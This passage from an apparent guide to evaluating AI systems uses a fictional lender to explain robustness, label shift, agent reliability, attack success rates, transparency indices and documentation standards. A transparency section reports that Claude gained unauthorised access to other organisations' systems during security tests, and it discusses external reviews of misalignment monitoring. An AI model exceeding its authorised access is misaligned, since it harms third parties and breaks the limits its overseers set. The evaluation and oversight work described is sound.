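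Exact calculations are usually too slow for large neural networks, so testers search for a change that flips the decision, and verification programs try to prove that none exists. Suppose a search finds such a change for 120 of 1,000 applicants, and verification rules one out for 820. The other 60 cases are unresolved, so between 82% and 88% of the decisions can't be flipped. A supplier that only ran the search would report 88%. A more thorough search could lower that figure, while better verification could only raise the 82%.

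The guarantee covers only the stated changes, so it doesn't apply to an applicant who hides $20,000 of debt. It also doesn't help in a recession, when every figure on the form may be correct but more borrowers with those figures default.

### The lender in a recession

Suppose a recession raises the default rate from 10% to 15%, while the model still catches 75% of defaulters and refuses 16.8% of good payers. This is a simple form of distribution shift called label shift. Defaulters are more common, but they look like past defaulters.

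| | 10% default | 15% default |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid loans | 250 | 375 |
| Good payers refused | 1,514 | 1,430 |
| AUROC | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Precision | 33.1% | 44.0% |
| Net benefit | 0.058 | 0.097 |
| Cost of errors | $3.764 million | $4.805 million |

AUROC stays the same under label shift, as *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) explains for credit risk. The performance ratio for accuracy looks excellent at 0.995, but errors cost the lender 28% more. Precision improves, and so does net benefit, because it is measured against approving everyone, which would now cost $13.5 million. This increase in net benefit correctly reflects that the model has become more useful, but not that the lender is losing more money.

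The extra $1.041 million comes entirely from the larger number of defaulters, since the model is no worse at distinguishing them from good payers. The 125 additional unpaid loans cost $1.125 million, and 84 fewer wrongful refusals save $84,000.

A real recession could also change who defaults. If people with clean payment records lost their jobs, the model might catch only 65% of defaulters, and its errors would cost $6.155 million. The lender can separate the causes of the increase by applying the old error rates to the new mix of applicants. That gives a cost of $4.805 million, so $1.041 million of the increase comes from having more defaulters and $1.35 million from missing a larger share of them.

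Calibration fails even under the simple shift. Suppose, as in the section on bias, that defaulters have an average predicted risk of 40%. If the model was calibrated before the recession, good payers must have had an average predicted risk of 6.7%. With 1,500 defaulters and 8,500 good payers, the predictions add up to 1,167 defaults, but 1,500 people default.

Tasche gives a standard correction for label shift. In terms of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), it is:

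new odds = old odds × (odds of the new default rate / odds of the old default rate)

A rise from 10% to 15% multiplies everyone's odds by 1.59. An applicant with a stated risk of 10% now has a real risk of 15%, and one with a stated risk of 6.5% has a real risk of 10%. If the lender leaves its threshold at 10%, it approves every applicant with a stated risk between 6.5% and 10%, although it should refuse them given its own costs.

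Correcting this recovers only part of the extra cost. Suppose 800 applicants fall into that range and their actual default risk averages 12%. Refusing them would prevent 96 defaults and turn away 704 good payers, saving $160,000, or about 15% of the extra cost. To recover more, the lender would need a better model.

The correction also requires an estimate of the new default rate, which the lender won't know for certain until the loans have run for a while. Tasche warns that many corrections can match the same new rate, and that the right one depends on what kind of shift has occurred.

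Medical image classifiers can become less reliable when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error generally grew with the difference in prevalence, and that decision rules tuned on the development data did not transfer to data with a different prevalence.

Default rates on real loans have changed by as much as those on the fictional ones. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 134,804 loans that the US platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose by about half, from 15.6% in the first set to 23.3% in the second. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched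 the outcomes. Shifting all the probabilities by a constant amount on the log-odds scale, as the correction above does, removed much of the mismatch.

They also measured the "oracle gap", the difference in performance between the old model and one trained on new loans, with both tested on the same new loans. A large gap would suggest that the old model does not reflect a change in who defaults. The gaps were small, but a subtle change could still have gone undetected. When the researchers deliberately altered some of the outcomes to test their checks, the checks detected only the larger alterations.

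### Reliability of agents

A loan model gives the same answer each time for the same application, but an agent's answers to the same input may vary, so its evaluators also need to measure that variation. The Princeton study of agents mentioned earlier has since grown to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measure them with twelve metrics.

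| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result in repeated runs, same types of action, same order of actions, similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Performance ratios under tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration of the agent's stated confidence, AUROC of that confidence, Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of the violations that occur |

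Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on one task. A task that the agent completes 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. One that it completes half the time scores 0, the minimum. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails.

The metric therefore gives different scores to the two refund agents described in the section on text and tasks, although both succeed 90% of the time. The agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds at the other half 80% of the time scores 0.68. The agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth scores 1. But an agent that fails at every task also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside a success rate.

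The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, chance alone raises the expected score from 0.64 to about 0.71 for a task the agent completes 90% of the time. Comparisons between agents should therefore use the same number of runs.

The researchers tested the models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They rewrote each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was.

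Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request. Their confidence became better calibrated on average, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

The metrics may explain part of the slow progress. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier-based score. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Most models already scored near the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, so those scores had little room to rise. Consistency can fall as an agent improves. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0.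 This can happen because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that was independent of accuracy.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. Twenty-six tasks are also too few to distinguish between models that perform similarly.

### Results for newer models

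Most of the latest models came out after that study. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get a question right four times out of four, and how often it would do so for all four variants in a family, or 16 runs in total.

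| Model | One run | Four runs of one question | All 16 runs of a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single run and 29 points behind on whole families. Refusals account for about four of those points.

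GPT-6.2 Astra is almost perfectly consistent from run to run. If its errors were spread evenly over all questions and runs, it would get about 70% of families completely right. It gets 92.4% because it makes most of its errors on a few questions, which it gets wrong every time. Running it again won't correct those errors, but an evaluator can find them.

These failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary simple questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong. The people who tried the original question in each family got 90.8% right, so the best models are more accurate than a typical person on these questions. The questions don't involve tools or long tasks.

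In this test, the more accurate models are generally also more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports a similar result for diagnosing the causes of computer failures. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three runs by only 2 to 7 points. The share solved in some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Rabanser and colleagues' finding that better models are hardly more reliable may therefore not hold for the latest models, at least on these kinds of tasks.

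Accuracy can't replace a direct measurement of reliability. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 difficult programming tasks, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only 9, compared with 36 and 15 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus would therefore be the better choice for a team that can check several attempts and keep the best, and GPT-6 Astra for one that needs the agent to succeed every time it repeats a task. On a single attempt, Opus was slightly more likely to earn full marks, doing so in 26.6% of runs compared with 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

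### When attack success rates can be compared

Evaluators usually summarise robustness to deliberate misuse as an attack success rate. This is normally the share of an attacker's goals that were reached, not the share of individual attempts that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates are invalid.

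The number of tries matters most. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 5% chance per try becomes a 40% chance of at least one success over ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries for each goal and the other had one. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

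A success rate per try can't always be converted into a rate over several tries, or the reverse. An average of 5% per try could mean that every goal has a 5% chance, or that one goal in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, in which case the rate after ten tries is still 5%. Suppose one supplier reports that 5% of attempts to extract customer data succeeded on a single try, and another reports 20% over ten tries. The second supplier's rate per try could be anywhere from 2.2% to 20%, so the lender can't tell which assistant is safer. It has to test both with the same number of tries, preferably as many as a determined attacker would make.

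Three other things must also match:

- The goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A system that answers the harmless ones is not unsafe.
- The definition of success. If one evaluator counts any reply other than a refusal and another counts only replies that reveal real customer data, their rates measure different things.
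- The quality of the judging. As with the email assistants, a grader can distort the comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both systems. In one of the researchers' examples, two systems that both fail 50% of the time get rates of 46% and 60%.

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the lender should also measure how many ordinary requests it completes. AgentDojo, a benchmark described in *Defining AI Agents*, measures the attack success rate and the share of useful work completed with and without an attack.

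### Choosing the test conditions

Nobody can test every possible change. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. The lender could choose its tests for the email assistant and the loan model like this:

1. Define failure. A wrong refund is a failure, and so is a correct refund without an identity check. Passing a doubtful request to staff should count as a success, as Pan and colleagues recommend, though the lender should limit how often it happens.
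2. Describe the expected use. This includes the languages customers write in, the databases the assistant relies on, and the range of default rates the lender might face. The LendingClub data suggest testing a rise of at least half.
3. Collect past incidents and count the opportunities for each. Suppose the assistant misread a date 12 times and quoted a wrong fee 3 times. If it handled 40,000 emails with dates and 500 about fees, the rates are 0.03% and 0.6%, so the fee error is 20 times as common per email. Without those totals, the records show what can go wrong but not how often.
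4. Add serious events that haven't happened yet, such as a recession or a leak of customer data. Incident records can't include them, and a new system has no records at all.
5. Rank the conditions by likelihood and harm, and choose a metric and a minimum result for each before testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also advises setting the minimums in advance, keeping the metrics separate, and considering more runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly.
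6. Run each test with and without the change, and include some damage that the test ought to detect. If deliberately deleting half of the payment records makes no difference to the results, the test is probably faulty.

A system that passes every test can still fail in use. If 300 independent attempts to extract customer data all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 similar attempts a year, that would allow up to about 100 leaks. The estimate assumes that future attackers behave like the testers, but real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed.

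A system that passes each test separately may still fail when two problems occur at once. During a recession, for example, more customers may write to the assistant about missed payments just as the database slows under the load. Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than expected. If each agent misses 10% of errors, together they would miss 1% only if their mistakes were independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

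Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its data change. A supplier may update a language model under the same name, so the lender should ask for a contract term that gives it notice of updates, and keep a fixed set of tests to rerun.

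## Measuring transparency

The lender can rerun its tests after updates only if the supplier tells it about them. Transparency includes whether suppliers disclose such facts.

Explaining individual decisions doesn't make a lender transparent. Even from an accurate refusal letter, an applicant can't learn that the model wrongly refuses 35% of the creditworthy women in group B.

Different people need different information:

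| Who | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Applicant | That a model was involved, what data it used, and how to correct them or appeal |
| Loan officer | What the model is for and where it tends to be wrong |
| Buyer | Test results for people like its own customers, known limits, notice of updates |
| Regulator or auditor | Error rates by group, logs, incidents |
| Outside researcher | Enough detail to repeat the tests |

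One document will rarely suit every audience. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an early plan for a documentation standard, gives the example of a company that publishes an overview of a dataset for the public, a report for security and privacy specialists, and a full report for engineers. An evaluator therefore has to decide which audience to measure transparency for.

### Complete documents that leave out the important fact

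Datasheets and model cards have become common. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use, limits and test results, including separate results for different groups of people.

The simplest metric for such a document is completeness, the share of template items that the developer has filled in. Suppose the lender compares two suppliers of credit models on five items and gives one point for each item disclosed.

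| Item | Supplier E | Supplier F |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 400,000 personal loans from 2019 to 2024 | Not disclosed |
| Intended use | Screening applicants for personal loans | Screening applicants for personal loans |
| Test results | Catches 78% of defaulters, refuses 15% of good payers | Catches 74%, refuses 17%, in a trial that lent to every applicant |
| Known limits | Less accurate for people without a credit history | Less accurate for people without a credit history |
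| Incidents | One, with its date and cause | One, with its date and cause |
| Score | 5 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |

Everything in Supplier E's document is true, but it leaves out that Supplier E tested its model only on people whom loan officers had already approved. The lender wants to use the model on everyone who applies, and the 78% may not hold for people an officer would have turned away. The template has no item for the choice of test cases, so Supplier E lost no points for the omission. Supplier F keeps its training data secret, but it tested its model on the kind of applicants the lender will have.

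The lender could add a sixth item to its template, though the next supplier may leave out something else. A better check is to list ten facts the lender needs for its decision, give the document to an employee who hasn't dealt with the supplier, and count how many of the facts that person finds. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) also recommends user testing. The result depends on who chooses the ten facts, but it measures whether the document helps the person who has to use it.

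### Repeating a published score

To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs the test cases, the exact version of the model, the instructions and settings, and the scoring method. If a developer publishes 20 scores with enough detail to repeat 12 of them, and an outsider gets the same result for 9, the reproducible share is 9/20, or 45%. A developer that counted only the 12 attempts would report 75%.

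What counts as the same result depends on the system. The loan model always gives the same output for the same application, so anyone who reruns it on the lender's 10,000 files should get exactly 750 true positives and 1,514 false positives. Any other result means the model, data or scoring is different. The email assistant's answers vary, so an outsider should run the test several times and allow for a margin of error.

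A reproducible score can still be misleading. If the developer trained the model on the test questions, outsiders will get the same inflated score as the developer did.

### Logs and the time to disclosure

A log is an automatic record of what a system does. Its coverage is the share of relevant events it contains. Measuring coverage requires a second source of information about those events, because the missing ones aren't in the log.

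Suppose the lender's payment system shows that the customer-service agent issued 1,000 refunds, and the agent's log has full records of 940. Coverage is 94%. If the customer database was failing during 80 of those refunds, and all 60 gaps are among them, coverage was only 25% during the failures, when an investigator would most need the log.

Even good logs are useful only if someone searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found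 no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, more than seven months after it happened but within six weeks of finding the missed transcripts. Most of the delay came before detection, so better monitoring would have shortened it far more than a stricter publication policy. Evaluators should therefore report the time to detection separately from the time between detection and disclosure.

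Average delays can also be misleading if they cover only the incidents a company chose to disclose. Suppose an auditor finds five incidents at a supplier. The supplier disclosed three of them, after 10, 20 and 30 days, and has kept two secret for a year. The median delay is 20 days for the disclosed incidents and 30 days for all five, so neither median shows that any incidents were kept secret. The share of known incidents disclosed within 30 days is 60%, which shows that two of the five were not disclosed in that time.

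### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index combines many disclosures into one score for each company that develops foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 concern its distribution, use and effects. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

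The 13 companies scored 40.69 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78, and the other ten averaged about 30. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
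| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Transparency scores rose sharply in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, partly because the method changed both times. In 2024, companies could for the first time submit information they had never published, which accounts for much of the rise. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The published figures imply that these four averaged about 22 and the other nine about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly 8 points of the 17-point fall.

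Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stricter indicators alone are unlikely to explain Meta's drop, since Amazon lost only two points and Google six.

The score measures what a company discloses, so a high score isn't evidence of good conduct. For example, one indicator covers the pay and working conditions of the people who produce training data, and a company would earn the same point for disclosing terrible pay as for disclosing generous pay. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, as long as readers don't assume that a high-scoring company is responsible.

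The equal weights are harder to defend. A company can earn one point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, and the same for disclosing how far its training data overlap with its test questions. A buyer can't properly interpret the company's benchmark scores without knowing about the overlap, yet no company, not even IBM, disclosed it adequately.

Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores partly reflect effort, because companies that wrote their own reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher. Companies publish many test results but often give too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. A buyer would learn more from the few indicators that matter for its decision than from the total score.

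### Two draft standards

NIST published Amironesei and Dunietz's draft standard for documenting datasets and models in July 2026. Its templates have seven fields for datasets and eight for models. For models, the draft requires only the field that identifies the model, recommends one on governance, and leaves the other six optional, including those on intended use, training and evaluation.

A supplier could therefore meet the template's requirements with little more than a name and a version number, so a buyer learns very little from compliance alone. The template is flexible because it has to work for every kind of organisation and model. Anyone may write a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory for a particular industry, and the draft includes a more detailed default profile. An association of lenders could write a profile that requires a description of the test applicants,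 which would have closed the gap in Supplier E's document.

The draft also doesn't cover whole systems. A document about the lender's model could be complete without mentioning the 10% threshold, the loan officers who can overrule the model or the software that writes the refusal letters. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, an advocacy group, asked NIST to cover systems after seeing the earlier outline. NIST has left systems for future work because it considers the practices for documenting them less mature.

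NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026. It plans to revise the text and submit it to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

CEN, a European standards body, is developing prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging, as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft is meant to support the EU's AI Act, which requires some systems to keep automatic logs and their providers to declare accuracy metrics. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was working. The reconstruction must be good enough for a regulator or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

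The lender could turn this definition into a metric by choosing 50 past decisions at random and counting how many an auditor can reconstruct from the logs alone, including the model version, the inputs and the threshold. This count would be more informative than the number of log entries.

In the draft, an event can also be an expected change that does not happen. If the customer-service agent issues a refund without checking the customer's identity, the missing check is an event that the log could record. Providers set the level of traceability partly according to the harm that could occur. If that harm would be irreversible, they must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and its cause.

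CEN sent the draft out for comment on 28 May 2026 and expects to publish it on 30 May 2027. Companies that follow the finished standard will be legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act only if the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

### How much to disclose

Disclosure lets outsiders hold a company to account and compare it with its rivals. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents AI companies' documents as trading cards so that readers can compare models and find gaps in the reporting. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further, arguing for publishing the evidence behind safety claims as well as the conclusions. With that evidence, companies could copy each other's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry could form their own views. Readers could also judge whether an outside evaluator had done a good job, which is difficult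 if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

There are also serious objections to transparency. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that test results that help a buyer assess a model may also help someone misuse it. If the lender published its exact scorecard, an applicant could calculate how much to overstate their income. Details of training data can expose personal information or a company's plans. Long documents take time to write and update, and readers may miss the important facts in them. A company that has to fill in a long form for every release may start treating completion of the form as the goal.

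Security and trade secrets are better arguments against publishing information than against showing it to an auditor in confidence. METR, the research group where Cotra works, has assessed Anthropic's claims about risk in this way.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would do well on a checklist. It has a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It covers methods, limitations and overall risk, with an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that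 Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, so they couldn't check it against other company data. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed no conclusions before publication.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July.

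Readers can't fully check that judgement. In the accompanying assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

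The lender could negotiate similar terms when it hires an auditor to examine a supplier's confidential test files. The auditor could mark whether each main conclusion rests on public or private evidence. If seven of ten rest on public evidence, readers can check those seven and will know which three they have to take on trust.

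## Linking metrics to business objectives and risk

The lender wants profitable, lawful lending, and none of the metrics described so far measures that directly. Improving the model's score on these metrics helps the lender meet that objective only if several assumptions linking the two are true.

### From the objective down to the model

The lender can write the links down as a chain, starting with the objective.

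| Level | For the lender | How the link to the level above can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Profitable, lawful lending | |
| Business indicator | Profit per applicant once the loans have ended | Profit rises because of illegal refusals |
| System metric | Cost of errors in final decisions, after loan officers have overruled some predictions | Decisions improve but take so long that good applicants borrow elsewhere |
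| Model metric | Net benefit on past applications | Officers overrule the new model when it is right |

It can test the lower two links by experiment, but has to judge the top one:

- Model to system: the lender gives its officers past applications with known outcomes. A random half come with the old model's predictions and the rest with the new model's. If the new model has a higher net benefit but the officers' decisions cost just as much, this link has failed.
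- System to profit: the lender runs an A/B test, which means randomly assigning new applicants to the old or the new system and comparing the results. Loans take years to end, so it may have to compare missed payments in the first six months, after checking on old loans that these predict the final losses.
- Profit to objective: no A/B test can show that the profit is lawful. For that, the lender needs legal advice and the error rates for each group.

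Testing the effect on profit requires many applicants. The lender currently earns $1,000 on each of 7,486 good loans and loses $9,000 on each of 250 bad ones, for a net profit of about $524 per applicant. A few unlucky defaults can hide a real improvement. The lender would need about 31,000 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $50 per applicant.

The travel site Booking.com uses a more efficient design that compares two models only on the cases where they disagree, according to *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), a summary of a paper by the company's researchers. Suppose the lender's models disagree on 10% of applicants. Half of these applicants would get a loan only from the new model, and 5% of that half would default. The other half would get a loan only from the old model, and 15% of that half would default. The gain is still $50 per applicant overall,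 but it is $500 for each applicant the models disagree on, and the lender could detect it with about 5,600 applicants.

*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that an A/B test can pick the wrong algorithm more often than an offline evaluation, which uses data the company already has. The two halves of an A/B test contain different people, so one algorithm may score higher by chance. An offline evaluation runs both algorithms on the same data, so chance tends to affect both scores in the same way. That advantage doesn't help if the old data are unlike the cases the system will handle, or if the offline metric measures the wrong thing.

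### Better scores without better business results

In 2019, Lucas Bernardi, Themis Mavridis and Pablo Estevez of Booking.com reviewed about 150 models the company had put into use. Machine learning projects had tended to earn more than the company's other successful projects, but further improvements to a model did not reliably earn more. Data Science Central gives the correlation between improvements in a model and in conversion (the share of visitors who book) as −0.1, which is practically no relationship.

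The researchers suggested four reasons, most of which could apply to a lender:

- There may be little left to gain. Even a perfect model could save the lender only the $3.764 million that errors now cost.
- The old and new models may agree about nearly everyone, so that few people are affected.
- The model may improve a substitute for the real goal. Booking.com's example is clicks that don't lead to bookings. A lender might get better at predicting late payments that borrowers later make up.
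- Very accurate predictions can unsettle customers, who may feel that the company knows too much about them.

A slightly more accurate model can lose money if it takes longer to respond. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%.

Offline scores may be useful even if they correlate weakly with live results at one company. Companies seldom run live tests of models that look much worse offline, and small differences between good models are hard to detect in any experiment.

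Offline metrics predicted live results much better at Amazon. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 offline metrics with the number of products people bought in live tests. The tests covered 114 pairs of ranking models, and in 101 pairs one model was clearly better. The best offline metrics scored the better model higher in 97% of those pairs.

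The choice of label made a large difference. The best metrics scored a ranking by what customers bought after each search. When Wang and colleagues replaced these purchases with estimated probabilities of purchase, agreement fell to between 66% and 78%. The estimates were, if anything, better at finding statistically significant differences between models, but they pointed to the wrong model more often. A lender that replaced actual losses with an estimated "credit quality" score could also end up choosing the wrong model more often.

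In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) also report significant alignment between offline metrics and online results at the retailer OTTO, including clicks, conversion after a click and units sold. They used a single model that could serve several test groups, each with a different balance of offline metrics, so they did not need to build a separate model for each group.

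Results for systems that write text or code are less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, covers a tool that suggests edits while developers write code. The team ran full A/B tests on 20 candidate models and compared the results with scores on five offline benchmarks. They found no statistically significant relationship after correcting for the number of comparisons. However, most of the correlations were based on only 8 to 10 experiments, so a useful relationship could easily have been missed.

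The final Copilot model also shows why a system needs its own metric. Microsoft tested the model against the previous system twice, once alone and once with changes to the software that displays the suggestions.

| Change from the previous system | New model only | New model and new display software |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that developers dismissed | +12.2% | −10.1% |
| Accepted characters still in place after five minutes | −11.6% | −2.4% |
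| Time until a suggestion appeared | −10.8% | −11.0% |

Both columns used the same model. When Microsoft's only change was to stop ignored suggestions from reappearing, dismissals fell by 22.4%. Neither change in dismissals would remain significant after correction for the 12 metrics in the test, so the exact figures are uncertain. The lender might likewise gain more by changing how it shows predictions to its officers than by improving the predictions.

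Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, show how a company can check an offline score against its own experiments. They work at Meta and studied a conversational assistant. Their offline score came from a classifier, a model that predicted whether a user would return within six hours. The live experiments measured engagement over seven days. The researchers divide the path from one to the other into three links:

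1. Does the label, in this case returning within six hours, represent the outcome the company wants?
2. Does the classifier respond to real differences between assistants, including behaviour that it did not see in training?
3. Do the test conversations, and the way of combining their scores, preserve the differences that appear in live experiments?

They advise checking the links in that order, because a larger set of test conversations can't repair a badly chosen label.

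The study covers 489 comparisons from 27 experiments. The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments run after the researchers had finalized their method. The classifier's raw score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of these comparisons. A composite of that score and a few other facts known before the experiment never pointed in the wrong direction, and it correctly identified 58 of the 68 statistically clear results.

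All 31 wrong calls came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers, and tier was one of the facts in the composite. Between models of the same tier, the composite was barely better than the raw score, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also chose their analysis after they knew the outcomes. Still, on a shared set of comparisons, the composite had an F1 score of 72%, while five other offline evaluators in use at the company scored from 0% to 47%. A team that trusts an offline score without such a check may be choosing models little better than at random.

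Even a perfect prediction of engagement would not show whether engagement serves the business objective. A user may return within six hours because the assistant was helpful, or because its first answer didn't work.

### Time saved and cost per successful task

Surveys from 2025 suggest that many companies can't find a financial effect from AI. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) cites one study of about 300 deployments in which roughly 95% of pilots had no measurable effect on profit, and another in which 88% of organisations used AI but only 39% attributed any operating profit to it. Ali and colleagues argue that a large part of the problem is that companies don't measure the effect properly. Their framework evaluates one use of a system at a time, including the people who check its work.

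Net time reduction is the share of working time saved after counting review time. If an employee takes six minutes to write an email but only two to check a draft that the lender's assistant produces almost instantly, the reduction is 67%. A supplier that ignored review time would report nearly 100%.

Cost per successful task is the total cost, including human effort, divided by the number of tasks completed correctly. Suppose one agent costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $0.60 and succeeds 95% of the time. If staff can finish each failed task for $5, the first agent, though cheaper per attempt, costs $2.40 per completed task, almost three times the second agent's $0.85.

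The reviewer catch rate is the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find. Ali and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of the errors in fluent drafts with citations, and that this share falls as errors become rarer. If they are right, human review is not the guarantee that companies often take it to be.

They combine these measures in a formula for yearly value, which adds up the benefits and subtracts costs and expected losses from errors. The approach is sound, but the published formula has two faults. It subtracts review time twice, once when calculating the time saved and again as a separate cost. It also treats the share of unsupported sentences as the share of faulty tasks, although one task can contain many sentences.

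These faults can change a decision. Suppose the lender's assistant drafts 40,000 emails a year, staff time costs $30 an hour, and each email has eight sentences. If 1.6% of sentences are unsupported, reviewers catch 70% of them, and each faulty email that reaches a customer costs $20, the results are:

| | Published formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Losses from faulty emails | $3,800 | $30,200 |
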